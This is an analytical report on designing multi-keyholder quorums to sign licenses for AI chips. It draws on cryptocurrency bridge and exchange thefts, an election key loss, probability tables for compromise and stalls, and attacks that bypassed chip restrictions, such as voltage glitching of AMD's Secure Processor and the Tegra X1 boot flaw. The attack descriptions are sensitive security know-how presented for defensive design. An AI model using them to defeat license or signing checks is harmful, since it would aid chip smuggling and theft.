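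Who runs the validators matters more than how many there are. Ronin blamed the theft on having too few, and planned to go from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. But if 11 of 21 validators had to sign, a company that ran ten and had permission to sign for another would be just as exposed.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, because Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Ronin found out when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. FXStreet's *Battle-hardened Ronin bridge to Axie reopens following $600M hack* (2022) reported that the bridge reopened in June with daily withdrawal limits and a circuit breaker.

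A daily limit would be harder to enforce on chip licenses than on bridge withdrawals. The bridge processes every withdrawal and can add them up, but a chip without a network connection can count only its own licenses. The keyholders' signing devices could enforce a limit on the total, but a thief who had copied the keys out of them could exceed it.

The leftover permission is the part of the Ronin case most likely to recur among license keyholders. If requests piled up, a keyholder might let another keyholder or the chipmaker sign on its behalf for a few weeks. That permission should have an expiry date, as the licenses do, so that no one has to remember to revoke it.

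Three months after the Ronin theft, an attacker took about $100 million from the blockchain project Harmony's Horizon bridge (Kharif and Shukla (2022), in *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony’s Horizon bridge*). Any two of the bridge's five validators could approve a transfer, according to Halborn's *Explained*, and the attacker stole two private keys. Harmony had stored each key in two parts, according to Sophos' *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys*, but that did not stop the theft. A bridge that signs automatically needs constant access to its keys, so an attacker who controls the machine that uses a key may not need to find the parts separately.

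Harmony then moved the Ethereum side of the bridge to a four-of-five rule. A thief now needed four keys instead of two, but the bridge would stop if two keys were lost or unavailable, where previously it would have taken four. CryptoPotato's *Harmony Hacker Declines $1M Whitehat Offer, Begins Laundering Stolen Funds* gives the old rule as two of four rather than two of five, but two keys were enough either way.

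### One false screen for every signer at Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing a signing key. The money was in a cold wallet, which keeps its keys off the internet, and several people had to sign each transfer. The signers used a program called Safe to prepare and review transactions, and Ledger hardware devices to sign them.

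The attackers broke into the computer of one of Safe's developers and changed the code that Safe's website sent to its users. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the altered code worked normally except when Bybit tried to move money out of its cold wallet. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the attackers emptied it.

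Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, said that they had all seen the correct address on the screen and that the web address was Safe's real one. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou had not checked the transaction on the display of his Ledger device before signing. That display was the only view of the transaction that did not come from the altered program. Such devices often show a complicated transaction only as a string of characters that few people can interpret, though, and approving one anyway is known as blind signing. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, asked whether blind signing was how the attackers had got past several signers.

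Requiring more signatures would not have helped. Suppose a license needs three of five keyholders, all five use the same program, and the program displays a renewal for a registered data center while giving them a license for smuggled chips to sign. Three honest keyholders would see nothing wrong and sign. Under a five-of-five rule, the other two would see the same screen and sign too.

It helps to let no more than m − 1 keyholders rely on any one program, the same precaution as with makes of security module. Every quorum then includes someone with a different view, provided that different people wrote the programs and the programs run on different equipment.

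Testing the program beforehand would probably not have exposed the attack, since the program misbehaved only with one customer and one kind of transaction. Altered licensing software could likewise handle thousands of renewals correctly and misreport one.

Bybit's signers also thought they were approving a payment when they were approving a change of control. A license scheme should make that confusion impossible. If the same keys sign both license renewals and updates to the list of keyholders, software could show a keyholder a renewal while sending the signing device an update. Each keyholder could instead use a different key for each purpose, so that a device holding only the renewal key could never help replace the keyholders.

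Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and returned to service in stages, according to Coinspeaker's *Safe{Wallet} Under Fire*. The rebuild made the program safer, but signers who rely on it alone still have only one view of what they sign. Earlier, in October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from the lending project Radiant Capital after compromising several developers' devices. There too, signers saw legitimate-looking data in Safe.

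### Approving a workload that nobody can see

Keyholders can probably avoid what happened to Bybit, because a chip license is much simpler than a cryptocurrency transaction. In Petrie's firmware design, a license contains a chip identity, a license number and an allowance, which would fit on a small display, though batched licenses would need software to check the list. IANA already confirms the hash of Verisign's request over a separate channel before signing it with the root key. A keyholder who does the same can be confident that the message matches the description on the screen.

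It is much harder to check whether the description is true. Suppose an operator requests a month of work for 20,000 chips and states that the chips will run a hospital booking system. The license contains nothing about hospitals, so each keyholder can verify every character of the message and still not know what the chips will do. At Bybit, the data sent to the signers' devices contained the real transaction, so a careful signer could in principle have found it. But the chips' workload is inside somebody else's data center, and may not have started when the keyholders sign.

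Asking more keyholders doesn't help if they all read the same application. Five governments that receive one form from one operator are in much the same position as five signers looking at one screen. They are better protected if their evidence comes from different sources. One could send an inspector, another could check electricity use, and a third could examine signed reports from the chips. The operator would then have to deceive at least one person who wasn't relying on the operator's account.

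An inspector can count chips, and electricity use shows roughly how hard they are working, but neither can easily distinguish a hospital booking system from a model that helps plan a coup. Reports from a guarantee processor could reveal more about the computation. But if every keyholder relied on the same make of processor, a flaw in it would mislead them all at once.

Keyholders could avoid some of this by approving only what they can check. To license "these 20,000 chips, for one month", they need to know who owns the chips and where they are. To license "hospital bookings only", they need to know what the chips are computing and be able to tell if that changes. Checking ownership and location is enough for most smuggling cases, but lawful owners who planned to seize power would pass both checks.

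### Servers that sign without a person

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit's signers had looked at a screen, but no person approved the Binance transfers. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, writes that nobody stole Binance's keys and that its own systems signed every transaction the attacker wrote. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, and about $2.8 billion was later frozen. The exchange Bitget had lost $387 million in the same way in September.

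The money came from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet and are designed to pay customers without human approval, so the theft is not an example of a quorum failing. But a license authority would have to sign at a pace similar to that of these wallets, one of which had processed more than 31 million transactions. Even after batching, the off-switch design could require 2 million approvals a day from each keyholder if every chip had its own hash tree.

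Requiring signatures from three of five automatic servers offers more protection than relying on one, provided they decide separately. Suppose each server signs a license if the chip appears in a registry of approved owners, and all five download the registry from the chipmaker every morning. An attacker who adds 10,000 smuggled chips to the registry gets three valid signatures for each of them without stealing a key or causing a server to malfunction.

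Each keyholder could instead keep its own registry and have a person approve every addition. The servers should also refuse requests when their number jumps suddenly. That might have reduced the losses from a 20-minute theft, but a smuggler could add a few dozen chips a week and stay under the limit.

### Locked out of an election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost a key. The vote used Helios, a program that encrypts ballots so that officials can count them without seeing how anyone voted. Each trustee held part of the key material, and the IACR required all three to take part in decryption so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome.

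One trustee irretrievably lost their private key, and because the encryption worked as designed, nobody could recover the election result. The IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in an announcement reposted in Gutmann (2025), *When your security is too secure*. It held the election again from November 21 to December 20 under a two-of-three rule. According to DIGIT, it also replaced the trustee and gave all three trustees written procedures for handling their keys.

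The new rule let any two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. The IACR had thought collusion a greater risk than a lockout, and heise online's *WTF* described the change as a slight weakening. One reader of Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, asked whether the change defeated the purpose of having three trustees. Another agreed and proposed three of five. That would still stop two trustees from colluding and would survive the loss of two keys, but the association would have to find two more trustees.

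With three keyholders, no rule can protect against both two colluders and one lost key. A license agreement between three major powers would have to choose between these protections.

The IACR's mistake delayed its election result by only about a month, because members could vote again. Losing a license key under a three-of-three rule could do far more damage, since chips with fixed public keys, as in the off-switch design, would stop working permanently. The trustees belonged to an association of cryptography experts, so it would be unwise to assume that licensing officials would never lose a key.

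### Four causes of failure

These cases have four main causes, and raising m helps with only some of them.

| Case | Quorum | Main cause | Would a larger m have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | Shared dependence | Yes, the attacker had only five signatures |
| Harmony | 2 of 5 | Theft of two keys | Probably, if the other keys were harder to steal |
| Bybit | Several signers | Deception | No, all the signers saw the same false screen |
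| IACR | 3 of 3 | Loss | No, a smaller m would have prevented the lockout |

In **independent theft**, an attacker breaks into m keyholders one after another, with no shortcut from one to the next. This is the threat an m-of-n rule handles best, and it is surprisingly rare among the incidents. Harmony may be an example if the attacker had to steal its two keys separately, but both keys belonged to the same bridge.

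**Shared dependence** means that one break-in, supplier or piece of software exposes several keys. At Ronin, one company ran four validators and had an old permission connecting it to a fifth. At THORChain, the exchange network robbed in May 2026, faulty signing software let one member work out the whole key. Chainflip may be a third case. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes an exchange protocol that required 100 of 150 validators to sign and replaced its key every three days, yet the thief's transaction carried a signature from the protocol's key. Chainflip found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation. An attacker could hardly have broken into 100 separately run machines in three days, so a flaw common to all of them seems more likely.

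Equipment can create the same weakness. White reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that more than 300 of these devices were emptied. Ledger traced them to one reseller, which operated in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. Researchers opened some of the devices and found an added chip and antenna that captured the owner's recovery words, which can be used to rebuild the key, and sent them to the thief over the mobile network. Three governments that bought their signing devices separately and stored them in separate vaults could still lose all three keys if they had all used that reseller.

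In a **deception** attack, no keys are stolen and the keyholders are honest. It succeeds when the attacker controls every source of information available to the people who sign, or to the servers that sign for them. **Loss** can happen without an attacker, and it is the only one of the four failures that a larger m always makes worse.

The remedies only partly overlap. Giving keyholders different software protects against shared flaws and screens that show false information, but it doesn't help when a keyholder loses a key. Adding spare keyholders makes a lost key less serious, but if they all work for the same company, an attacker can find more keys in one place.

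### How far the cryptocurrency record carries over

The attackers in these cases are fairly similar to the ones a license authority should expect. The FBI attributed the Ronin theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. It also blamed North Korean hackers for the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). These state-backed groups will spend weeks targeting one employee or supplier, and a state that badly wanted AI chips could do the same.

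Anyone can spend stolen cryptocurrency, but a forged license is useful only to someone who has chips to run, so a license authority would attract fewer attackers. Those attackers would have more reason to stay hidden than a thief who needs to empty a wallet only once, because a smuggler who had stolen three keys would want to use them for years.

Sky Mavis admitted that it had made security trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption", according to Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*. A government agency with certified equipment might also be more careful. But Ronin set its threshold low to keep withdrawals moving when validators lagged, and an agency would feel similar pressure if thousands of chips were about to stop.

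The largest gap in the record is that none of the main cases involves m keyholders who agreed to abuse their power, or a government that ordered them to sign. At Ronin and Bybit, no legitimate signer willingly took part in the theft, so an outsider had to steal keys or trick the signers. Collusion and government coercion are central dangers for a chip license, especially if the aim is to prevent a seizure of power, and the cryptocurrency record is almost no guide to how often they would occur.

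The record also consists mostly of failures. CertiK, a blockchain security company, counted 11 wallet breaches in November 2026, with losses of $207.6 million (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*). The tally doesn't include wallets that nobody broke into or false transactions that an alert signer refused. Without those numbers, nobody can work out how likely a given quorum is to fail in a year.

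Thefts are probably also easier to find than lockouts, because anyone can see large transfers on a public blockchain, but a company that loses too many keys to reach its own money may never mention it. The IACR had to explain its lockout because its members were waiting for a result. Four well-documented cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not which one a license authority should expect most often.

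## Calculation: choosing m and n

Arithmetic can partly make up for the missing failure rates. With a guess at each keyholder's chance of failing, one can calculate the chance that the whole quorum fails and see which design choices change it a hundredfold and which hardly matter. The guesses may be poor, but comparisons between designs are usually still more reliable than the percentages themselves.

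### The two formulas

A quorum can fail in two directions. An attacker may control at least m keys and issue any license, or fewer than m keyholders may be available when a license is due. Let p be the chance that an attacker controls a given key during some period, such as a year, and let q be the chance that a given keyholder is unavailable at a given moment. If the keyholders fail independently of one another, the binomial formula gives both chances:

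chance of compromise = sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

chance of a stall = sum of C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from n − m + 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keyholders out of n. The second sum starts at n − m + 1, the size of the blocking set.

In a 3-of-5 scheme, there are ten ways to choose three keys, so if p is 5%, the chance that an attacker has exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. The chances of four and five stolen keys add another 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%. If q is also 5%, the chance of a stall is the same, because it takes three absences to stop the quorum.

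| Rule | Chance of compromise | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 makes a compromise 39 times less likely and a stall about 20 times more likely. At these probabilities, the change is worthwhile only if a compromise does more than 19 times as much damage as a stall. An authority worried mainly about smuggling might doubt that the damage is so unequal, since a compromise would let some diverted chips run again while a stall could idle lawful data centers everywhere. An authority that feared a seizure of power would accept many more stalls.

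With nine keyholders, the tradeoff between preventing theft and avoiding stalls nearly disappears. A 5-of-9 rule resists theft about as well as a 4-of-5 rule and stalls almost 700 times less often.

The two 5% figures differ in that an absent keyholder usually comes back, while a stolen share stays usable until somebody replaces it. Refreshing shares therefore greatly lowers the probabilities in the first column. A 5% chance of theft per year is about 0.43% per month. If keyholders refresh their shares monthly, a thief has to steal three within the same month, and the yearly chance of compromise under 3-of-5 falls from 0.12% to about 0.0009%. This assumes that each refresh also removes the thief's access to the keyholder's machine, because a thief who still controls it gets the new share.

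### When one cause exposes several keys

Multiplying the chances together is legitimate only if the keyholders fail separately, and several of the robbed cryptocurrency quorums did not. Suppose that in 1% of periods a single cause, such as a flaw in software that all the keyholders use, exposes every key. The chance of compromise becomes

1% + 99% × (binomial chance)

For 3-of-5 this is 1.11%, almost ten times the earlier figure. For 5-of-9 it is 1.003%, and even a hundred keyholders could not bring it below 1%.

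Engineers who assess nuclear plants face the same problem with backup pumps and generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook describes the beta factor model, which assigns a fixed fraction of each component's failures to a cause that disables the whole group. If a key has a 5% chance of compromise and a fifth of that comes from a shared cause, the chance of compromise under 3-of-5 is 1.06%. The method suits cases with little data. The NRC uses alpha factors for its own plant models, which give separate chances for an event that hits exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. Partial failures harm a quorum much less than failures of the whole group. If a flaw exposed two particular keys out of five in 2% of periods, the chance of compromise under 3-of-5 would be about 0.4%, because the thief would still need one of the other three.

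The best measurements of dependence come from computer networks. In *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (2006), Nath, Yu and colleagues replayed records of real outages against storage systems that can rebuild a file from any m of its n pieces. A file becomes unavailable when fewer than m pieces can be reached, just as a quorum stalls when fewer than m keyholders can be reached. If outages were independent, a file stored 8-of-16 would be unavailable about 30 times less often than one stored 1-of-4, but with the outages that actually occurred, it was unavailable about 100 times more often.

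A large outage can reverse a ranking of quorums that assumes independent failures. If 60% of all computers fail at once, a file that can be recovered from any 1 of 4 pieces has about a 13% chance of becoming unreadable, while a file that needs 8 of 16 pieces has a 72% chance. This doesn't justify 1-of-4 licensing, because a thief would then need only one key.

Nath and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, doubling or tripling n brought little improvement. The largest 1% of the shared outages caused most of the damage, and those were the hardest to predict from past patterns. Even if five keyholders have failed only one at a time for ten years, they could share a flaw that exposes all of them in the eleventh year.

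### Counting causes instead of keys

A design team usually can't estimate the chance of a shared failure, but it can find out which keys would fail together:

1. List everything that could expose more than one key, such as a make of security module, a signing program, a hosting company or a government.
2. Write down which keys each of these covers.
3. Find the smallest number of causes that together cover m keys. This is the real collusion threshold.
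4. Do the same for n − m + 1 keys to find the real blocking set.

Suppose keyholders A and B use one make of module, C and D use another, and E uses a third. Under a 3-of-5 rule, flaws in any two makes expose at least three keys, so the quorum is effectively two of the three makes. If each make has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of compromise is 0.73%, compared with 0.12% if all five keyholders used different makes. If A, B and C all used the same make, a single flaw would be enough, and the chance would be at least 5%.

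Votes can also cluster. Aarne and Petrie mention splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. If three states appoint three representatives each and all nine act independently, a 5-of-9 rule has a 0.003% chance of compromise. If the representatives obey their governments, any two states control six votes, and the chance is 0.73%, more than 200 times higher.

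The first step is the hardest, because shared parts are easy to miss. The NRC lists environment, design, manufacturer and maintenance among the things that link failures, and warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. In 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven backup pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant failed because of the same fault in their packing. Two makes of security module could similarly contain the same cryptographic library. The keyholders may also share something outside the signing devices. In the custody design that the Ethereum Foundation describes, one policy engine checks every request before it reaches the signing nodes. With this design, an attacker who controls the engine can get a license approved however many nodes there are.

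### How many dishonest or missing keyholders a rule survives

Designers can also work without probabilities by deciding how many failures the quorum must survive. Let f be the number of keyholders who may be dishonest, and u the number who may fail to sign for any reason, including refusal. The dishonest keyholders must fall short of a quorum, so

m ≥ f + 1

The keyholders who remain must still be able to form one, so n − u ≥ m. Together these give

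n ≥ f + u + 1

A group needs a 3-of-5 scheme to tolerate two dishonest keyholders and two missing signatures. A dishonest keyholder who also refuses to sign counts toward both numbers. If two dishonest keyholders refuse to sign while an honest one is ill, three signatures are missing (u = 3), and the group needs a 3-of-6 scheme.

This is not enough if two different quorums might approve contradictory things, such as two lists of keyholders or two versions of the rules. Any two groups of m chosen from n keyholders have at least 2m − n members in common. An honest keyholder in both groups would refuse to sign the second approval, so the common members must outnumber the dishonest ones:

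2m − n ≥ f + 1

Since m can be at most n − u, this requires n ≥ f + 2u + 1. If u equals f, the smallest solution is n = 3f + 1 and m = 2f + 1.

With one dishonest keyholder, that means 3-of-4. Suppose D is dishonest, and A, B and D approve a new list of keyholders. A conflicting list also needs three signatures. D will sign again and C may sign in good faith, but the third signature must come from A or B, who are honest and have already approved the first list. Under 2-of-3, a dishonest C could sign one list with A and another with B.

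A 3-of-5 rule has the same weakness, since two groups of three may share only one member. That member could notice an owner collecting too many licenses from different groups, but a dishonest member would keep quiet. Even an honest member would notice only by checking each request against a record of what they had signed.

Computer scientists know these limits from protocols that keep a group of machines in agreement when some are malicious. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, argue that counting tolerated failures misses useful differences between systems. By that count, 3-of-4 and 4-of-5 are equally good, because each survives one failure. When each machine had a 1% chance of failing, the five-machine system was up to 60 times less likely to approve conflicting operations, but it stalled 1.67 times as often.

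The same comparison works for keyholders with a 5% chance of dishonesty and a 5% chance of absence.

| Rule | Dishonest keyholders needed for conflicting approvals | Chance of that many | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 23% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 7-of-9 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.84% |

A 3-of-5 rule may still be fine for ordinary renewals, because licenses for two different chips don't contradict each other, but it is a poor rule for deciding who the keyholders are.

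### How long a license should last

The stall figures exaggerate the danger to chips, because a chip with time left on its license keeps running while the keyholders are away. Suppose operators can apply for a renewal some days before the old license expires. Chips then stop only if the quorum is unavailable for that entire renewal window:

chance of stopping = chance that the quorum is unavailable when the window opens × chance that the outage outlasts the window

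Suppose outages of the whole quorum last three days on average, about as long as the jammed safe delayed IANA's ceremony, and the chance of an outage lasting another W days is e^(−W/3). For a seven-day window, that chance is 9.7%.

| License length | Renewal window | Average time between stoppages, 3-of-5 | Average time between stoppages, 4-of-5 | Longest a chip can run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
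| 6 days | 2 days | 28 years | 17 months | 8 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 340 years | 18 years | 21 days |
| 30 days | 14 days | 7,500 years | 390 years | 44 days |

The last column adds the length of the license to the length of the renewal window, because an operator who renews on the first day of the window has the rest of the old license as well as the whole new one. Anything that makes chips more tolerant of an outage also makes them slower to stop when keyholders want them to.

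When the formula gives a figure like 7,500 years, something outside it, such as a fault in software that all the keyholders use, would stop the chips first. The table suggests that a longer window can compensate for a stricter quorum. With 14-day licenses, 4-of-5 would stop chips less often than most data center equipment does, and stealing enough keys to meet the quorum is far harder than with 3-of-5.

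None of this helps if keyholders deliberately refuse to sign, because a boycott can outlast any window. If two of five keyholders under a 4-of-5 rule stop signing for political reasons, the others have at most 44 days to negotiate when licenses last 30 days.

Aarne and Petrie think the rules in their scheme could last longer as the firmware matures, but might need shorter lifetimes again if AI developed so fast that governments had to revise the rules often.

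### Weighted votes and nested rules

The binomial formulas do not apply when votes are unequal. Instead, one must list the combinations that make a quorum and add up their probabilities. *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* defines the general version of the stall probability as the probability that every quorum has lost at least one member.

Suppose a treaty body has two votes, four governments have one each, and a license needs three votes. If each key has a 5% chance of compromise, an attacker has a 0.97% chance of getting three votes, about eight times the figure for an ordinary 3-of-5. The chance of a stall falls to 0.07%. If the license needs four votes instead, the attacker's chance is 0.07% and the chance of a stall is 0.97%. The extra vote makes the treaty body's failures count twice, so it makes sense only if the treaty body is unusually reliable.

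A nested rule requires a quorum from each of several groups. For example, a license might need signatures from two of three domestic bodies and two of three foreign ones. This takes four signatures, like a 4-of-6 rule, but two must come from each group.

| Six keyholders | Compromise, independent keys | Compromise, if one cause exposes all domestic keys in 1% of periods | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
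| Any four of six | 0.009% | 0.15% | 0.22% |
| Two of three domestic and two of three foreign | 0.005% | 0.012% | 1.4% |

If the keyholders are independent, the nested rule is hardly safer than 4-of-6 and stalls more than six times as often. It helps when a government can give orders to all the domestic bodies, because that government would need two foreign signatures rather than the one required under 4-of-6. The nested rule therefore suits an authority that fears a seizure of power at home, but it also lets two domestic bodies block every license.

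Even an unreliable signer can be useful in a nested rule. Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, used an algorithm to search for the best way to combine credentials that people might lose or leak. When some were easy to leak but never lost, like the answers to security questions, the best rule required them plus half of the strong credentials.

For licenses, the weak credential could be an automatic server that checks whether the chip's owner is on an approved list. Suppose an attacker can fool the server 30% of the time, and each of four keyholders has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 5% chance of being absent. A 3-of-4 rule has about a 1.45% chance of failing, either by letting an attacker approve a license or by blocking a legitimate one. Requiring two keyholders and the server reduces this to 0.47%. But if the server is offline 1% of the time, the total rises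 to 1.47%, which is no better than the 3-of-4 rule.

### Different quorums for different decisions

Renewals are frequent, and a stalled renewal shuts down working chips. Changes to the list of keyholders are rare, and a delay usually does little harm, but a thief who controls the list controls everything. Nine keyholders might therefore use three rules.

| Decision | Rule | Chance of compromise | Chance of a stall |
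|---|---|---|---|
| Renew an existing license | 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Issue a chip's first license | 6-of-9 | 0.0001% | 0.06% |
| Change the keyholders | 7-of-9 | 0.000003% | 0.84% |

This arrangement works well against smuggling, because a smuggled chip that has never had a license faces the stricter rule. It works less well against a seizure of power, because the plotters' cluster would probably already have licenses and need only renewals, which fall under the weakest rule. An authority worried about this could require six signatures for renewals by very large clusters.

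Two decisions with different quorums can still conflict. Groups of size m₁ and m₂ have at least m₁ + m₂ − n members in common, and to prevent a conflict these must again outnumber the dishonest keyholders. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign a new version of the rules, and some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one. If there were five approvers and any three could extend the old version, the overlap would be 5 + 3 − 5 = 3, so secretly extending it after everyone had signed the new version would take three dishonest approvers.

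### What published models recommend

Most work on choosing m and n concerns cryptocurrency wallets. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) modeled each key as safe, lost, leaked (an attacker has a copy), or stolen (only the attacker has it). Eyal compared every possible rule for up to five keys, including rules that treat keys unequally. With three keys, 2-of-3 was the best choice across a wide range of probabilities. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of leaking, the model gives 2-of-3 a 1.45% chance of failure, which equals the sum of the two 0.73% figures above before rounding.

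Theft in Eyal's sense gives the attacker a key and deprives the owner of it. If theft is the only danger, adding a fourth key to a three-key scheme gives no more protection, because two stolen keys out of four defeat both 2-of-4, where the thief has enough to sign, and 3-of-4, where the owner has too few. The binomial formulas don't account for this because they treat compromise and absence as separate events. A government that seized a keyholder's office would be committing this kind of theft, which is a reason to prefer an odd number of keyholders.

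When loss, leaks and theft were all possible but rare, the best rule for four keys accepted either one particular key with any other, or the remaining three together. This is equivalent to giving the first key two votes and the others one each, which makes the total odd, and requiring three of the five votes.

Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, looked for the best ratio of m to n. In their model the owner's chance of having enough keys is 1 − aτ²/2 and the attacker's is 1 − bτ²/2, where τ stands for m/n. The ratio that minimizes the expected loss is

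τ = √((b − a) / (ab))

With a = 1 and b = 2.5, τ is 0.77, which is close to 4-of-5 or 7-of-9. But at that optimum the owner has a 30% chance of being locked out, so the example illustrates the method and shouldn't guide a real choice. The model also treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same rule, but if each keyholder has a 5% chance of being compromised, 4-of-6 is 84 times less likely to be compromised than 2-of-3.

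Ray and Saraswathi find that making keys harder to steal justifies a higher threshold, because in their model better security makes the attacker's chances fall faster as the threshold rises. This conflicts with the binomial model, in which better security makes theft of several keys so rare that requiring another signature adds little protection. If the chance of theft drops from 5% to 0.1% while the chance of absence stays at 5%, the best choice for five keyholders falls from three signatures to two. The binomial model is more convincing for licenses because it counts actual keys, whereas Ray and Saraswathi chose their curves to get a formula they could solve. In both models, more reliable keyholders justify a higher m.

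Ray and Saraswathi also studied thresholds that fall with time, such as 2-of-3 becoming 1-of-3 after a year, which protects owners who lose keys. A chip could have a similar fallback in case its keyholders disappeared. But a smuggler with one key could store the chips for a year until the threshold fell.

### Probabilities that nobody has

All these results depend on how often people lose or leak keys, which no one has measured. Eyal called studies of this "critically missing", and two years later Mouallem and Eyal still knew of no public statistics. Under 3-of-5, the chance of compromise is 0.001% if each key has a 1% chance of being compromised, and 5.8% if each has a 20% chance. If each key's chance is above 50%, adding keyholders to a majority rule makes compromise more likely.

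Coercion is harder to estimate than lost keys and broken devices, which could be counted. A government doesn't pick its targets at random. If it needs three keyholders, it will go after the three who are easiest to threaten, so the average chance of coercion across all five is a poor guide to theirs. It can also wait until they are weak. Frank and colleagues suggest assigning higher probabilities to members from an enemy state and updating them as the geopolitical situation changes, but they don't say where the numbers would come from.

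Keyholders may also refuse in order to bargain, and the likelihood of this depends on m. Under 4-of-5, any two keyholders can stop every chip, so two governments that want a concession have a reason to refuse. Under 3-of-5, the same two governments would achieve nothing by refusing and probably wouldn't try. The formula treats q as fixed while m changes, so it underestimates how much a high m raises the risk that chips stop running.

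Alliances affect both columns of the tables. If three of the five keyholders belong to the same military alliance, they may sign independently for years and then act together in the first serious crisis, licensing their own clusters and refusing everyone else's. A cautious designer would count them as one party, which could then meet the 3-of-5 threshold alone. Keeping any single alliance below three keys requires keyholders from outside it, who are also the most likely to refuse to sign.

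## Laboratory and field attacks on license enforcement in chips

A quorum protects only the signature on a license. An attacker who can make the chip ignore the signature check needs no keyholders, so a bypass limits the security a quorum can provide, just as a flaw shared by every keyholder does. If there is a 5% chance that someone bypasses the check, adding keyholders cannot bring the chance of misuse below 5%.

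No AI chip has a license check yet, so the closest evidence comes from attacks that removed built-in restrictions from graphics cards, game consoles, server processors and a one-dollar microcontroller. For a smuggler with thousands of chips, the cost of unlocking each additional chip matters more than the cost of unlocking the first.

### Restrictions that ordinary software removed

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers do with its chips. Cryptocurrency miners had been buying up graphics cards that gamers wanted, so Nvidia designed the RTX 3060, a gaming card released in February 2021, to roughly halve its own speed when it detected Ethereum mining. The company said the limit would be hard to remove because the chip, the card's firmware and the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) authenticated one another.

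Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally undid the mining limit by releasing a test driver that still contained internal development code. Some cards then mined at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but owners already had copies. Because the driver was genuine Nvidia software, authentication did not block it.

Nvidia put a revised mining limit on later cards. By August 2021 the developers of a mining program had recovered about 70% of full mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that owners could download to restore full speed on most models.

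The mining limit had to distinguish mining from games, so miners could evade it by changing how their software behaved. A rule that required five signatures for a large training run but only one for everyday work would have the same weakness. An ordinary license check would be harder to evade this way because it doesn't have to recognize what the chip is doing.

Another Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch game console, had a worse flaw. In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a mistake in the chip's startup code. Anyone with physical access to a console could use it to run their own code before secure boot had checked anything, with little more than a USB cable. Another group had found the flaw independently.

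The startup code was fixed in the chip at the factory, so nobody could repair the roughly 15 million consoles already sold. Only later consoles had corrected chips. License designs put their most trusted code in the same place, so a bug in the code that counts the keyholders' signatures would be just as permanent.

### Forcing a chip to make a mistake

An attacker can make correct code give the wrong answer by disturbing the chip while the code runs. A momentary voltage drop, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light can make a processor skip an instruction or misread a number. If this happens during a security check, the check may pass when it should fail.

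In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Robert Buhren and colleagues used voltage drops to attack the Secure Processor, a small processor inside AMD's server chips that checks AMD's firmware at startup and manages the encryption that hides cloud customers' data from the cloud company. With a cheap microcontroller attached to the motherboard, they got the Secure Processor to accept their public key in place of AMD's and run their code. The attack worked on all three generations of server chips they tried.

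A failed attempt required only a restart, and each attempt took about three seconds. Once the team had found the right settings for that processor, the equipment could make about 1,100 attempts an hour unattended. At that rate, a fault that works once in a thousand tries would succeed about once an hour.

Buhren and colleagues also described what an attacker could do next, such as decrypting a customer's memory. AMD's firmware has a debugging feature that does this, but only if the customer allowed it in advance. Replacement firmware could ignore that setting, just as replacement license firmware could ignore an empty allowance.

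Swapping the public keys would also defeat a multisignature license, unless the keys were built into the chip's circuits. Even then, an attacker could cause a fault as the chip compares the number of valid signatures with the required three. Checking three signatures therefore doesn't force an attacker to cause three faults, unless the chip needs the result of every check to work.

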